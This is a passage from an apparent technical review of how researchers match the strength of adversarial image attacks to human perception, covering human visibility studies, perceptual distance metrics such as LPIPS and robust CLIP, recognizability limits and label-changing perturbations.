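| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was more than five times the tolerance Δ, so the exact value of Δ hardly matters. A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, also failed, with a gap of 1.01. It was designed to fool networks it had no access to, and it fooled the target on only 3.6 percent of images.

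Fazlija and colleagues ran each attack at only one setting, so these results don't yet calibrate attack strength. Natural Color Fool fooled the target far more often than AdvPP and was far easier to spot, but a weaker version might have been less successful and less visible. To calibrate with the same test, a researcher could weaken each attack until its gap falls to a common value, such as 1 or 0.2, and then compare success rates.

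GPT-4o can partly replace human raters. Fazlija and colleagues gave it the same instructions and rating scale they had given to people. Rating almost 3,000 attacked images with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with 50 people. GPT-4o rated 95.8 percent of unaltered images as real and caught roughly nine in ten images from four of the attacks. It did worst on AdvPP, the subtlest of the six, where its average rating of 0.50 was on the "real" side of the scale and the human average was on the "modified" side. A researcher could therefore use GPT-4o to discard obvious attacks cheaply, but would still need human raters for any attack it misses.

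### What the answers depend on

A calibration needs only the order of the attacks, so a change in procedure that raises or lowers every percentage in a study by a similar amount does not harm it. The calibration can become unreliable when a change affects some attacks more than others, or when someone combines percentages from different studies.

Much depends on how willing people are to answer "different". In the simplest model from signal detection theory, the visibility of an attack is

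d′ = z(P) − z(γ),

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The L∞ attack at a budget of 8, with 39 percent "different" answers against 4.1 percent for identical pairs, has a d′ of 1.46. Suppose a warning had made participants so suspicious that they called 20 percent of the identical pairs different. With the same d′, they would have answered "different" for 73 percent of the attacked pairs, although the images were no easier to tell apart.

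Studies vary a lot in what they tell participants. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants first saw an unaltered image and one attacked at 8/255, which taught them what to look for, and then judged 50 single images. *Pushing the Frontier* also included a test in which people sorted 25 attacked and 25 clean images. They flagged 42 percent of the attacked images at a budget of 16 and 27.4 percent at a budget of 8. They also wrongly flagged more clean images at the lower budget, so the difference between the two percentages understates the drop in visibility.

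In the comparison of four attacks, participants were told that half of the 40 images were unaltered and had to choose the 20 most altered, but all 40 had been attacked. Because everyone had to flag exactly half the images, the four attacks' flagging rates must average 50%, and each attack's rate depends on the other three. If the most visible attack were replaced with a fainter one, the other three would be flagged more often even though their images hadn't changed. The test can therefore rank these four attacks, but its percentages mean little outside this comparison.

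The choice of answers also affects how a result can be interpreted. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers viewed pairs of face photographs side by side and answered that the first was perturbed, that the second was, or that "both images are the same". The paper reports chance-level performance for a budget of 4/255 and concludes that the changes were invisible. With three answers, chance is one in three. But someone who sees no difference and answers honestly will always choose "same" and never be counted as correct, so a score of one third could also come from people who noticed something. The number of times people chose the wrong image would help distinguish guessing from noticing.

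People can also be sensitive to changes that they do not report. Google DeepMind (2024) showed participants two attacked versions of a picture of a vase, one that a model labeled as a cat and one that it labeled as a truck, and asked which looked more like a cat. Participants typically felt that their choice was arbitrary, yet they chose the cat version more often than chance would predict. Lepori and Firestone, in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, argue from experiments on adversarial speech that people cannot explicitly report much of what they perceive, so direct questions can misestimate it. A change may therefore affect people even when few of them answer "different".

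Whether people see the original may well change how the attacks rank by visibility. A car recolored from red to blue is obvious next to the original but unremarkable on its own, whereas grainy noise looks wrong even without a comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues always showed the original, which may partly explain why ReColorAdv was so visible in their study. Recoloring would probably be harder to notice in single images, although the color attacks in *SCOOTER* were crude enough for people to spot without the originals. Viewing time could also change the ranking if looking longer helps people notice a slight warp more than it helps them notice noise, but none of these studies varied it.

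The rating of an unaltered image depends on what else is in the study. In *SCOOTER*, unaltered images averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but 0.72 alongside the ACA images and 0.59 alongside those from AdvPP. People also spent more than 8 seconds on each image in those two experiments, compared with about 6 in the others. Subtle alterations apparently made them doubt the real photographs too. This affects the ranking, because SemanticAdv images have a slightly higher average rating than ACA images, but ACA images are rated closer to the unaltered images in their own experiment.

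The target network matters too, as OpenAI's pictures of an espresso maker showed. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that visible artifacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked networks trained against each attack. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, and they suggest this is one reason two of the color attacks looked more garish in their study than in the papers that introduced them.

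To check whether the choice of target explained their results, they also counted how many of four ordinary networks each attacked image fooled, and compared that count with how the image looked to people. The correlations were weak, from −0.16 to 0.08 depending on the attack, so images that fooled more networks were not much easier or harder to spot. But because all of these images came from attacks on the robust network, the check does not show how visible the attacks would have been if they had targeted an ordinary network.

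### Attacks that nobody or everybody notices

The method is limited for weak attacks because people sometimes call identical images different. They did so for 4.1 percent of identical pairs, compared with 6 percent of JPEG pairs at the small budget. With 667 answers, the 6 percent figure has a margin of error of ±1.8 percentage points before any correction for clustering, so the attack is barely distinguishable from no attack. Halving its budget again would change the result by too little to measure.

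Once an attack is strong enough that every answer is "different", any stronger attack would get the same score of 100 percent. If all 667 answers were "different", a researcher could conclude only that people miss the attack less than about 0.45 percent of the time.

Asking people to grade the difference makes it possible to compare a somewhat wider range of distortions. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) had 36 people compare pairs of images and score them 1 for no visible difference, 2 for a visible but not annoying difference, and 3 for an annoying one. The average was below 2 for budgets from 1 to 8 and above 2.5 for budgets of 16 and 32. But scores can also get close to the end of a graded scale. In *SCOOTER*, cAdv and Natural Color Fool averaged −1.67 and −1.69 on a scale that ends at −2, which leaves little room to show that one is more visible than the other.

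Visible attacks are still legitimate. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) calls it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test Fog, Snow or Gabor, and their method would have little to measure at budgets where these overlays are plainly visible.

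## Using LPIPS and other computed distances in place of people

Researchers cannot run a new human study for every attack, budget, network and set of images. Laidlaw and colleagues needed 14,000 answers to cover 21 combinations of attack and budget on one dataset. Training would need far more, because adversarially training one CIFAR-10 network, with 10 search steps per image and 100 passes over 50,000 images, produces up to 50 million altered images. The attacker also has to know at every step which small change would affect the visible difference most, and people can't supply that gradient.

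To calibrate attacks with a computed distance, a researcher keeps the target network the same and adjusts the strength of each attack family until the average distance between attacked images and originals is equal across families. The calibration's reliability depends on how well the distance matches human judgment.

### From SSIM to LPIPS

An older substitute for human judgment is the structural similarity index measure (SSIM), which the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists among the usual measures of imperceptibility. It compares two images a and b in small windows, using the mean μ and variance σ² of the pixel values in each window and the covariance σ_ab between the two:

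SSIM = (2μ_aμ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)].

The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second factors compare contrast and structure. The average over all windows lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 for identical images, so researchers use 1 − SSIM as a distance. Because SSIM compares windows at the same position in both images, it is a poor measure when content has moved.

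Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS, which compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. A layer of such a network outputs a stack of grids, called channels, each of which responds to some pattern such as an edge at a certain angle. The version that Laidlaw and colleagues use takes four steps:

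1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, divide the list of channel values by its L2 norm, so that every list has length one.
3. Divide all values in layer l by √(w_l h_l), where w_l and h_l are the layer's width and height, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join the results into one long vector φ(x) for each image and take the L2 distance, d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

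When computed with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the distance uses five layers. The activations at these layers are never negative, so the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. A budget of 0.5 requires the channel lists of the two images to have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.975, where 1 means they match exactly.

Zhang and colleagues also multiply each channel by a weight learned from human judgments, and they leave the distance squared. An LPIPS value from one version is therefore not a valid budget in the other. Distances also depend on the network, with AlexNet giving values about twice as large as a ResNet-50 does.

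The human judgments come from BAPPS, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel image patches with about 484,000 answers. Each person saw a patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) reports how well different measures predict these choices, where guessing would score 50 percent. Pixel L2 distance and SSIM both score about 63 percent, two versions of LPIPS score 68.7 and 70.1 percent, and people score 73.9 percent when predicting one another's choices.

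### Pixel changes, warps and recoloring on one scale

In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019), Jordan, Manoj and colleagues used both distances to compare attacks whose budgets have no common unit. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with pixel changes, with warps and with both at once. The network had been trained against the combined attack. In the table, the pixel budget is in units of 1/255 and the warp budget is the largest displacement in pixels.

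| Pixel budget | Warp budget | Accuracy under attack | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.2% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |

In the first two rows, a warp with a budget of 1.6 moves images almost twice as far, by either distance, as a pixel attack with a budget of 8. Anyone comparing defenses at these two settings would be using a warp that is stronger, and probably more visible, than the pixel attack.

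The mixed attacks show that an attacker who combines families can do more damage at a given perceptual distance than the matched single-family budgets suggest. Adding a warp of at most 0.4 pixels to the full pixel attack lowers the network's accuracy by 13 points and lowers both distances. Jordan and colleagues also dropped the budgets and searched for the smallest LPIPS distance at which an attack succeeds. Allowing warps as well as pixel changes reduced the average distance by 32 percent, and every image still fooled the network.

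Laidlaw and Feizi added recoloring, which that study did not include. They used AlexNet-based LPIPS to measure the distance produced by ReColorAdv, pixel changes and combinations of the two. They too found that combining the attacks raised the distance little and sometimes lowered it, and that a combination gave the lowest distance for a given strength.

Neither paper checked the scale against human judgments of the attacked images. Laidlaw and colleagues did, using their perceptibility study. For each of the 21 combinations of attack and budget, they compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 with an ordinary AlexNet and slightly lower with an ordinary ResNet-50. Even with a randomly weighted network, LPIPS correlated better with the answers than pixel L2 distance did.

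They also measured five attacks on ImageNet-100 with several distances. The L2 and L∞ distances varied widely between warps, recolorings and pixel attacks, but the LPIPS distances were similar for attacks that people notice about equally often. A single LPIPS budget of moderate size can therefore cover all five attacks, whereas an L2 or L∞ budget would have to be huge.

### What a correlation of averages leaves open

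With only 21 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.86 to 0.98 even if the points were independent. Each attack contributes three points, so they are not independent.

Averaging also hides how much single images vary. Each point covers about 133 image pairs, so differences between pairs largely cancel. Suppose that the visibility of a pair depends on the average LPIPS distance of its combination, plus scatter that has nothing to do with LPIPS. If averages over n pairs correlate at r, single pairs then correlate at only

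r₁ = r / √(r² + n(1 − r²)).

For r = 0.94 and n = 133, that is 0.23. The true figure may be much higher, but r = 0.94 alone does not show that it is.

The averages may be enough for choosing budgets by average distance. An attack limited by LPIPS, however, applies the limit to each image separately, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold at which people notice a change may differ from image to image. The BAPPS scores are more informative here because they concern single comparisons, and LPIPS closes a little over half of the gap between the scores of pixel distance and people. It does better in clear cases. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, selected 12,227 comparisons on which everyone had agreed, and AlexNet-based LPIPS matched the human choice in 92.4 percent of them, against 79.7 percent for L2. But the distortions in BAPPS, such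 as blur, noise, compression and the flaws of image-processing software, were not optimized to fool a network.

### Attacks and training with an LPIPS budget

PPGD and LPA, the two LPIPS-limited attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues developed, are different ways of searching for a solution to the same problem:

maximize L(f(x̃), y) subject to d(x, x̃) ≤ ε.

Here x̃ is the attacked image, and L is the classifier's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right label.

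PPGD adapts ordinary projected gradient descent. Near the current image, a small change δ moves the activation vector φ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ. The most damaging step of LPIPS length η points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L, scaled so that ‖Jδ‖₂ = η. JᵀJ is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the step with five rounds of conjugate gradient, a standard method for solving large systems of equations. It then moves the image back within the budget if necessary.

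LPA replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximizes

L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows with the distance outside it. The attack starts with λ at 0.01 and runs five rounds of gradient steps, multiplying λ by ten after any round that ends outside the budget. If the last image is still outside the budget, a final step moves it back inside.

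At a budget of 0.5, one defended ImageNet-100 network had 28.7 percent accuracy under PPGD and 2.4 percent under LPA. Its accuracy under PPGD was 45.2 percent when the attack used a cruder method to project images back within the budget.

Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) uses such attacks to train a classifier to resist them. It minimizes the worst loss within the LPIPS budget, averaged over training images. Running LPA in full at every training step would take too long, so PAT uses a single round in which λ rises from 1 to 10. It also skips the final step that brings images back within the budget, so some training images exceed it. On CIFAR-10, training without that step at a budget of 0.4 gave results close to training with it at 0.5, so two PAT networks with the same nominal budget may have trained against attacks of different sizes.

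PAT also comes in two forms. In the external form, a separate network such as AlexNet measures the distance. In the self-bounded form, the classifier measures it with its own activations. These change as the classifier learns, so a budget of 0.5 allows a different set of images at the start of training than at the end.

### The circularity objection

Researchers can use LPIPS to set attack budgets and also to limit the distortions used in training a defense. If they do both, a good score may reflect the properties of LPIPS more than those of human vision.

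1. LPIPS is computed by a neural network, and an attacker can fool that network as well as the classifier.
2. Some images within a small LPIPS budget therefore look very different from the original, and some images outside it look the same.
3. PAT trains on images within an LPIPS budget, so it prepares a classifier for changes that LPIPS rates as small, whether or not people would agree.
4. If the researcher then chooses test budgets by LPIPS, the test also consists of changes that LPIPS rates as small.
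5. The classifier can then score well even if it fails on changes that people would overlook but LPIPS rates as large.

The evidence for the first two steps is strong. Kettunen and colleagues took 30 photographs and measured the LPIPS distance between each one and a slightly noisy copy. They then pushed each photograph toward a completely different picture while staying within that distance. The results were plainly different images, with a pixel L2 distance about 16 times that of the noisy copy. They also made changes that were tiny in L2 distance and hard to see, but that raised the LPIPS distance to 1.7 or 3.1 times the average between unrelated photographs, depending on the network.

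They trace both failures to how unevenly LPIPS responds to pixel changes, which an optimizer can exploit by moving in either its most or least sensitive directions. Averaged over ten images, a small change in the most sensitive direction produces about 112 million times the squared LPIPS distance of an equally large change in the least sensitive direction.

Ghildyal and Liu tested a wider range of distances on comparisons where the distance had agreed with people. They tried to make the distance rate the closer image as the farther one by altering that image by less than 4 of 255 steps per color value. They succeeded on 78 percent of comparisons for AlexNet-based LPIPS, 54 percent for SSIM, 24 percent for L2 and 21 percent for DISTS, another network-based distance. They judged by eye that the changes were invisible and did not run a study. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues had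 not tested the robustness of LPIPS itself.

The objection fails at the fourth step against the main results of Laidlaw and colleagues, because their test budgets came from the study with people for ImageNet-100 and from earlier work for CIFAR-10, not from LPIPS. The CIFAR-10 budgets were also not small when measured by LPIPS. The average test attack had an AlexNet distance of 1.13, compared with a training budget of 1. For the self-bounded form, the average was 0.88, compared with a training budget of 0.5. PAT was therefore tested on changes larger than most of those it had trained on.

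The reply does not extend to scores under PPGD and LPA, whose limits do come from LPIPS. Two CIFAR-10 networks allow a rough check, one trained with distances computed by AlexNet and the other with distances it computed itself. The average test attack exceeded their training budgets by a similar proportion. Under PPGD and LPA, which also used AlexNet distances, the network trained with AlexNet distances did better, with 17.8 and 4.9 percent accuracy compared with 13.1 and 2.1. It did worse against the other four attacks taken together, with 16.7 percent compared with 21.9. Circularity would produce this pattern, but the effect is not consistent. On ImageNet-100, the network trained with AlexNet distances was ahead under PPGD and slightly behind under LPA.

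LPIPS budgets also match human judgment less well when an attacker optimizes within them, since people noticed LPA at a budget of 0.5 about as often as PPGD at a budget of 1.0. This mismatch is much milder than the failures Kettunen and colleagues produced, probably because LPA is designed only to fool the classifier, while they were trying to change how the picture looked.

### Distances that are harder to fool

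*E-LPIPS* proposes averaging LPIPS over many random shifts, flips, rescalings and color changes, applying the same ones to both images each time. To fool this distance, an attacker must find a change that works under nearly all of these transformations. In the test that pushed photographs toward other pictures, the result ended up about 3 times as far away as the noisy copy, instead of 16 times. E-LPIPS agreed with people on BAPPS about as well as LPIPS did. But a precise measurement takes at least 300 evaluations, which is a lot of computation inside an attack. E-LPIPS can also be easier to fool than LPIPS based on the VGG network. Ghildyal and Liu made warps that fooled AlexNet-based LPIPS and applied them to other distances. The warps reversed 21 percent of E-LPIPS's correct judgments but only 6 percent of those of VGG-based LPIPS.

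Later work used larger networks and adversarial training. DreamSim (2023) combines three large image networks and tunes them to match human judgments in the NIGHTS dataset. It agrees with people very well on ordinary images, but *LipSim* (2023) shows that L2 changes of at most 1.0 raise the DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6 on average. *LipSim* also proposes a replacement distance with a mathematical guarantee against small L2 changes, while *R-LPIPS* (2023) trains LPIPS adversarially.

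Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, start instead from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They retrain it so that its output barely changes when an image is altered by up to 4/255 in L∞, and then measure the distance between two images by the cosine similarity of their outputs. The table gives the share of human choices that each distance predicts correctly, first on unaltered images and then after an L∞ attack of 4/255 on the reference image. Croce and colleagues tested several variants, and the CLIP row is for one that they also adjusted to NIGHTS.

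| Distance | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

The robust CLIP distance is by far the hardest to fool, and it loses almost no accuracy on unaltered images. The BAPPS columns matter more for calibrating attacks because BAPPS covers distortions of a single patch, while NIGHTS covers pose, perspective, the number of objects and similar features of content. On BAPPS, the attacked CLIP distance is right only 30.2 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

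This kind of robustness could also skew a calibration. Training a distance to be less sensitive to small pixel changes will shrink the distances it gives for pixel attacks, but may not shrink those for equally visible warps or recolorings. If it doesn't, matching budgets on that distance would allow larger pixel attacks than people would consider equivalent. Croce and colleagues attacked their distances only with L∞ and L2 changes, so their results do not show how large this effect is.

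Another option is a distance that doesn't use a neural network. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) combines differences in texture and color, and reports better agreement with people on BAPPS than earlier distances, especially for distortions of shape. That makes it a candidate for comparing warps with other attacks. It could still be vulnerable to attack, though, since small pixel changes reversed more than half of the correct judgments made by SSIM, which also uses no network.

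## Matching budgets by whether people can still name the object

Nearly everyone would notice fog, snow or striped noise at almost any budget large enough to cause classifier errors, so for these attacks it is more useful to ask whether people can still recognize the labeled object. Kang and colleagues' definition of an attack requires that the true label stay unchanged in the judgment of a person or an ideal labeler.

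Write R(A, ε) for the recognizability of attack A at budget ε, and R₀ for the share of unaltered images that people label correctly. If researchers accept a loss of τ, the largest budget they can use is

ε_max(A) = max { ε : R(A, ε) ≥ R₀ − τ }.

### The study behind ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether people could still recognize images at the medium budgets of their benchmark. Four paid raters chose a label for each image from a list, taking about four seconds on average, and the majority answer was used. Raters were told that one of the labels was right and asked to choose "too corrupted" only when necessary.

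The table shows the results next to the accuracy of two networks at the same budgets. One is a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The other is DINOv2, which had no adversarial training.

| Attack | People correct | Corrupted or ambiguous | ConvNeXt correct | DINOv2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 4.2% | 76.1% | 86.1% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% | 39.0% | 14.3% |
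| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% | 12.8% | 29.9% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 46.2% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% | 23.8% | 42.6% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% | 30.2% | 14.2% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% | 12.9% | 17.7% |

Kaufmann and colleagues report that people averaged 91.2 percent accuracy on the attacked images, 4.2 points below the unaltered ones, although the eight rows average 90.8. Glitch lowered accuracy the most, by 15 points at the medium budget. It turns the image gray, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colors within each bar. With a tolerance τ of 6 points, the other seven attacks would pass and Glitch would need a smaller budget.

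The smaller differences mean little. Raters marked 4.2 percent of the unaltered images as corrupted or ambiguous but 0.6 percent of the JPEG ones, and the attack is very unlikely to have made the images clearer. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 images per row. If so, a score of 92 percent has a margin of error of about ±2.4 points, which leaves the order of most of the attacks uncertain.

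The instruction to avoid the "corrupted" option probably raised the scores as well, because it gave raters who could not make out the object a reason to guess.

### Why recognizability gives only an upper limit

Wood overlays the image with rings like those in a sawn log, and Kaleidoscope with colored polygons. People name the object about equally well under both, at 91.4 and 93.0 percent, but the ConvNeXt is right on 47.9 percent of the Wood images and 2.5 percent of the Kaleidoscope ones. People chose from a shorter list of labels than the network's 1,000, so their scores are not directly comparable with the network's, but this difference does not explain why the network does so much worse on Kaleidoscope than on Wood.

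DINOv2 does better under Kaleidoscope than under any other attack. Its scores may be too high, since a stronger search wiped out its accuracy under L∞ attacks, but the contrast with the ConvNeXt is large. An attack's difficulty depends on the network, so we cannot predict it from whether people can still recognize the object.

Recognizability is good for setting an upper limit on budgets, but poor for deciding which budgets below that limit are equally strong. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured human accuracy under 14 kinds of random corruption, including noise, blur and frost. In every case accuracy fell slowly at first and then, past a turning point, much faster. Before the turning point, a large change in budget barely affects recognizability, so a wide range of budgets would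 all "match" at 92 percent accuracy. After it, the curve is steep enough to match budgets precisely, say at 50 percent, but by then people can no longer name the object in half the images, and the test is no longer fair.

### How much frost, noise and blur people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, looked for the stopping point directly. They did not express it as a setting of the software that corrupts the image, because one setting can have opposite effects on different images. Brightening a dark photograph may reveal a car, while brightening a pale one may wash it out. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates from a statistical model of images and eyesight how much of the original's information a person can still extract. Their measure of visual change is

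Δᵥ = 1 − VIF,

which runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for a complete loss. They also set it to 0 when the change is invisible or improves the picture.

About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each image showed a car. For each of eight corruptions, five people judged each of 1,000 corrupted images, and other people judged the originals. The researchers sorted the images by Δᵥ and set the limit at the Δᵥ where accuracy fell significantly below that on the originals. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 for four corruptions.

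| Corruption | Limit on Δᵥ, ImageNet | Limit on Δᵥ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Change of RGB values | 0.82 | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Color jitter | 0.48 | not tested |

On ImageNet, the limits range from 0.48 to 0.98 depending on the corruption, so Δᵥ does not measure recognizability on a common scale. A researcher who gave every corruption a Δᵥ of 0.8 would be well inside the limit for blur and far outside it for color jitter. The limits also differ between datasets; for example, people tolerate much less frost on the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

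These limits are probably too generous for most benchmarks. Telling cars from everything else is easier than picking one of 1,000 labels, and a person can often do it from an outline. The significance test adds to the problem because a small sample can miss a real drop in accuracy, so the same procedure with fewer participants would tend to give higher limits. Fazlija and colleagues avoided this in their study of visibility by requiring evidence that the attack was within a tolerance, and the same kind of test would work here.

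Shen and colleagues made the task harder, with 16 categories instead of two, and recruited 7,718 participants. They also found a way to score a network without choosing a limit. Let s_h(v) be human accuracy at visual change v and s_m(v) the network's accuracy. Their human-relative index is

HMRI = 1 − ∫ max(0, s_h(v) − s_m(v)) dv / ∫ s_h(v) dv,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A network loses points only where people do better, so it pays no penalty for failing on images that nobody can name. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.52 on frost, where 1 would mean that it was at least as accurate as people at every level. The published figures imply that people averaged about 81 percent over the whole range of frost.

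The two studies also compared their ranges with ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark that applies each corruption at five preset strengths. Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's range exceeded the human limit for brightness but fell short of it for frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise. Shen and colleagues divided the scale of Δᵥ into 40 equal bins and found that ImageNet-C had enough frost images to fill only 44 percent of them, while their own test set filled them all.

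Human data are expensive to collect, but some can be reused. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the human curves for four types of noise, or between those for five types of blur, so one study could set the limit for a whole group. Frost, brightness and motion blur belonged to neither group.

Applying these limits to attacks takes more care, because both studies used random corruptions. An attacker who controls the frost could put it where it hides the object, so that people fail at a lower Δᵥ. But Kang and colleagues found that their optimized snowflakes were fainter than random ones and fooled the network more effectively. VIF is also unsuitable for warps, since it models only local losses of signal and added noise. Nobody in these studies rated fog, because Kaufmann and colleagues' Fog attack was not among the eight they showed to people.

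### Small pixel changes that alter the label

Pixel budgets need an upper limit too, even though most pixel attacks are hard to see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the limit for a single image x with label y as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a class other than y },

where O is the label that people would give. An image that people can't label at all does not count as another class. A budget below ε*(x) leaves the label of x intact. A budget above it contains at least one image that people would put in a different class, and a classifier that keeps its answer throughout the budget must get that image wrong.

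Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images on MNIST. For each digit, their program searched the training set for a digit of another class and tried small rotations and shifts to match the two as closely as possible. It then moved the first digit toward the second as far as the budget allowed. For L0, which counts changed pixels, it grouped the pixels that differed between the two digits into clusters and changed only some of the clusters. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

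Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 percent of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic (about 26 pixels changed) | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Goodfellow's 7 and 9 differed by more than the customary L∞ budget of 0.3, but at least a quarter of the digits altered by hand at that budget were not safe. The share could be higher, since a more skillful editor might have changed more digits.

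A budget of 0.4 is so large that a benchmark using it can reward wrong answers. Another group had trained a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87 percent accuracy on MNIST under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people on only 63 percent. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12 percent. The guarantee is valid, but it treats the original label as correct even when the digit has become something else.

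Such a budget can also rank networks in the wrong order. When the automatic L∞ attack at 0.3 had changed a digit's correct label, an undefended network gave the new label 33 percent of the time, and a network trained against L∞ attacks at 0.3 never did. Ordinary robust accuracy would rank the second network far higher. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

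The problem also arises with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. One of the L2 budgets that Kang and colleagues use is 4,800 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or 18.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. That budget would almost allow the swap if both papers used images of the same size.

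A single budget can work on every image only if the distance puts all images with the same label as x closer to x than any image with a different label. Anyone with such a distance could classify images perfectly by giving each one the label of its nearest labeled example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that building the distance is as hard as solving the classification task. This applies to LPIPS and its successors as much as to L2.

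### Human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images

The handmade digits show what a budget permits, which may be worse than what an ordinary attack produces. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked the images that a standard benchmark generates. They ran AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, on their best CIFAR-10 network at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. The network kept 73.71 percent accuracy, so the attack succeeded on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

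Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled those images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labeled the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was about 25 percent lower on the attacked images, and at least 21 percent lower for each person.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labelers named the object correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 percent of these, most labelers gave the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognizable object of another class, while the rest showed no clear object.

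If people labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues present this as an upper bound, and the MNIST experiment suggests why the true figure could be lower. A network can keep the original label on an image that no longer fits it, and the benchmark counts that label as correct without anyone checking. But the attack did not cause every human error, since people also mislabeled some of the unaltered images.

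Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent. The gap between them hardly changes, from 16.8 points to 17.0, so the invalid images don't explain why the network does worse than people, although they do explain why nobody could score 100 percent on this benchmark.

Like visibility, the share of invalid images depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily. A budget that seems acceptable in a human study of attacks on an undefended network could therefore produce many invalid images when the attack targets a well-defended one.

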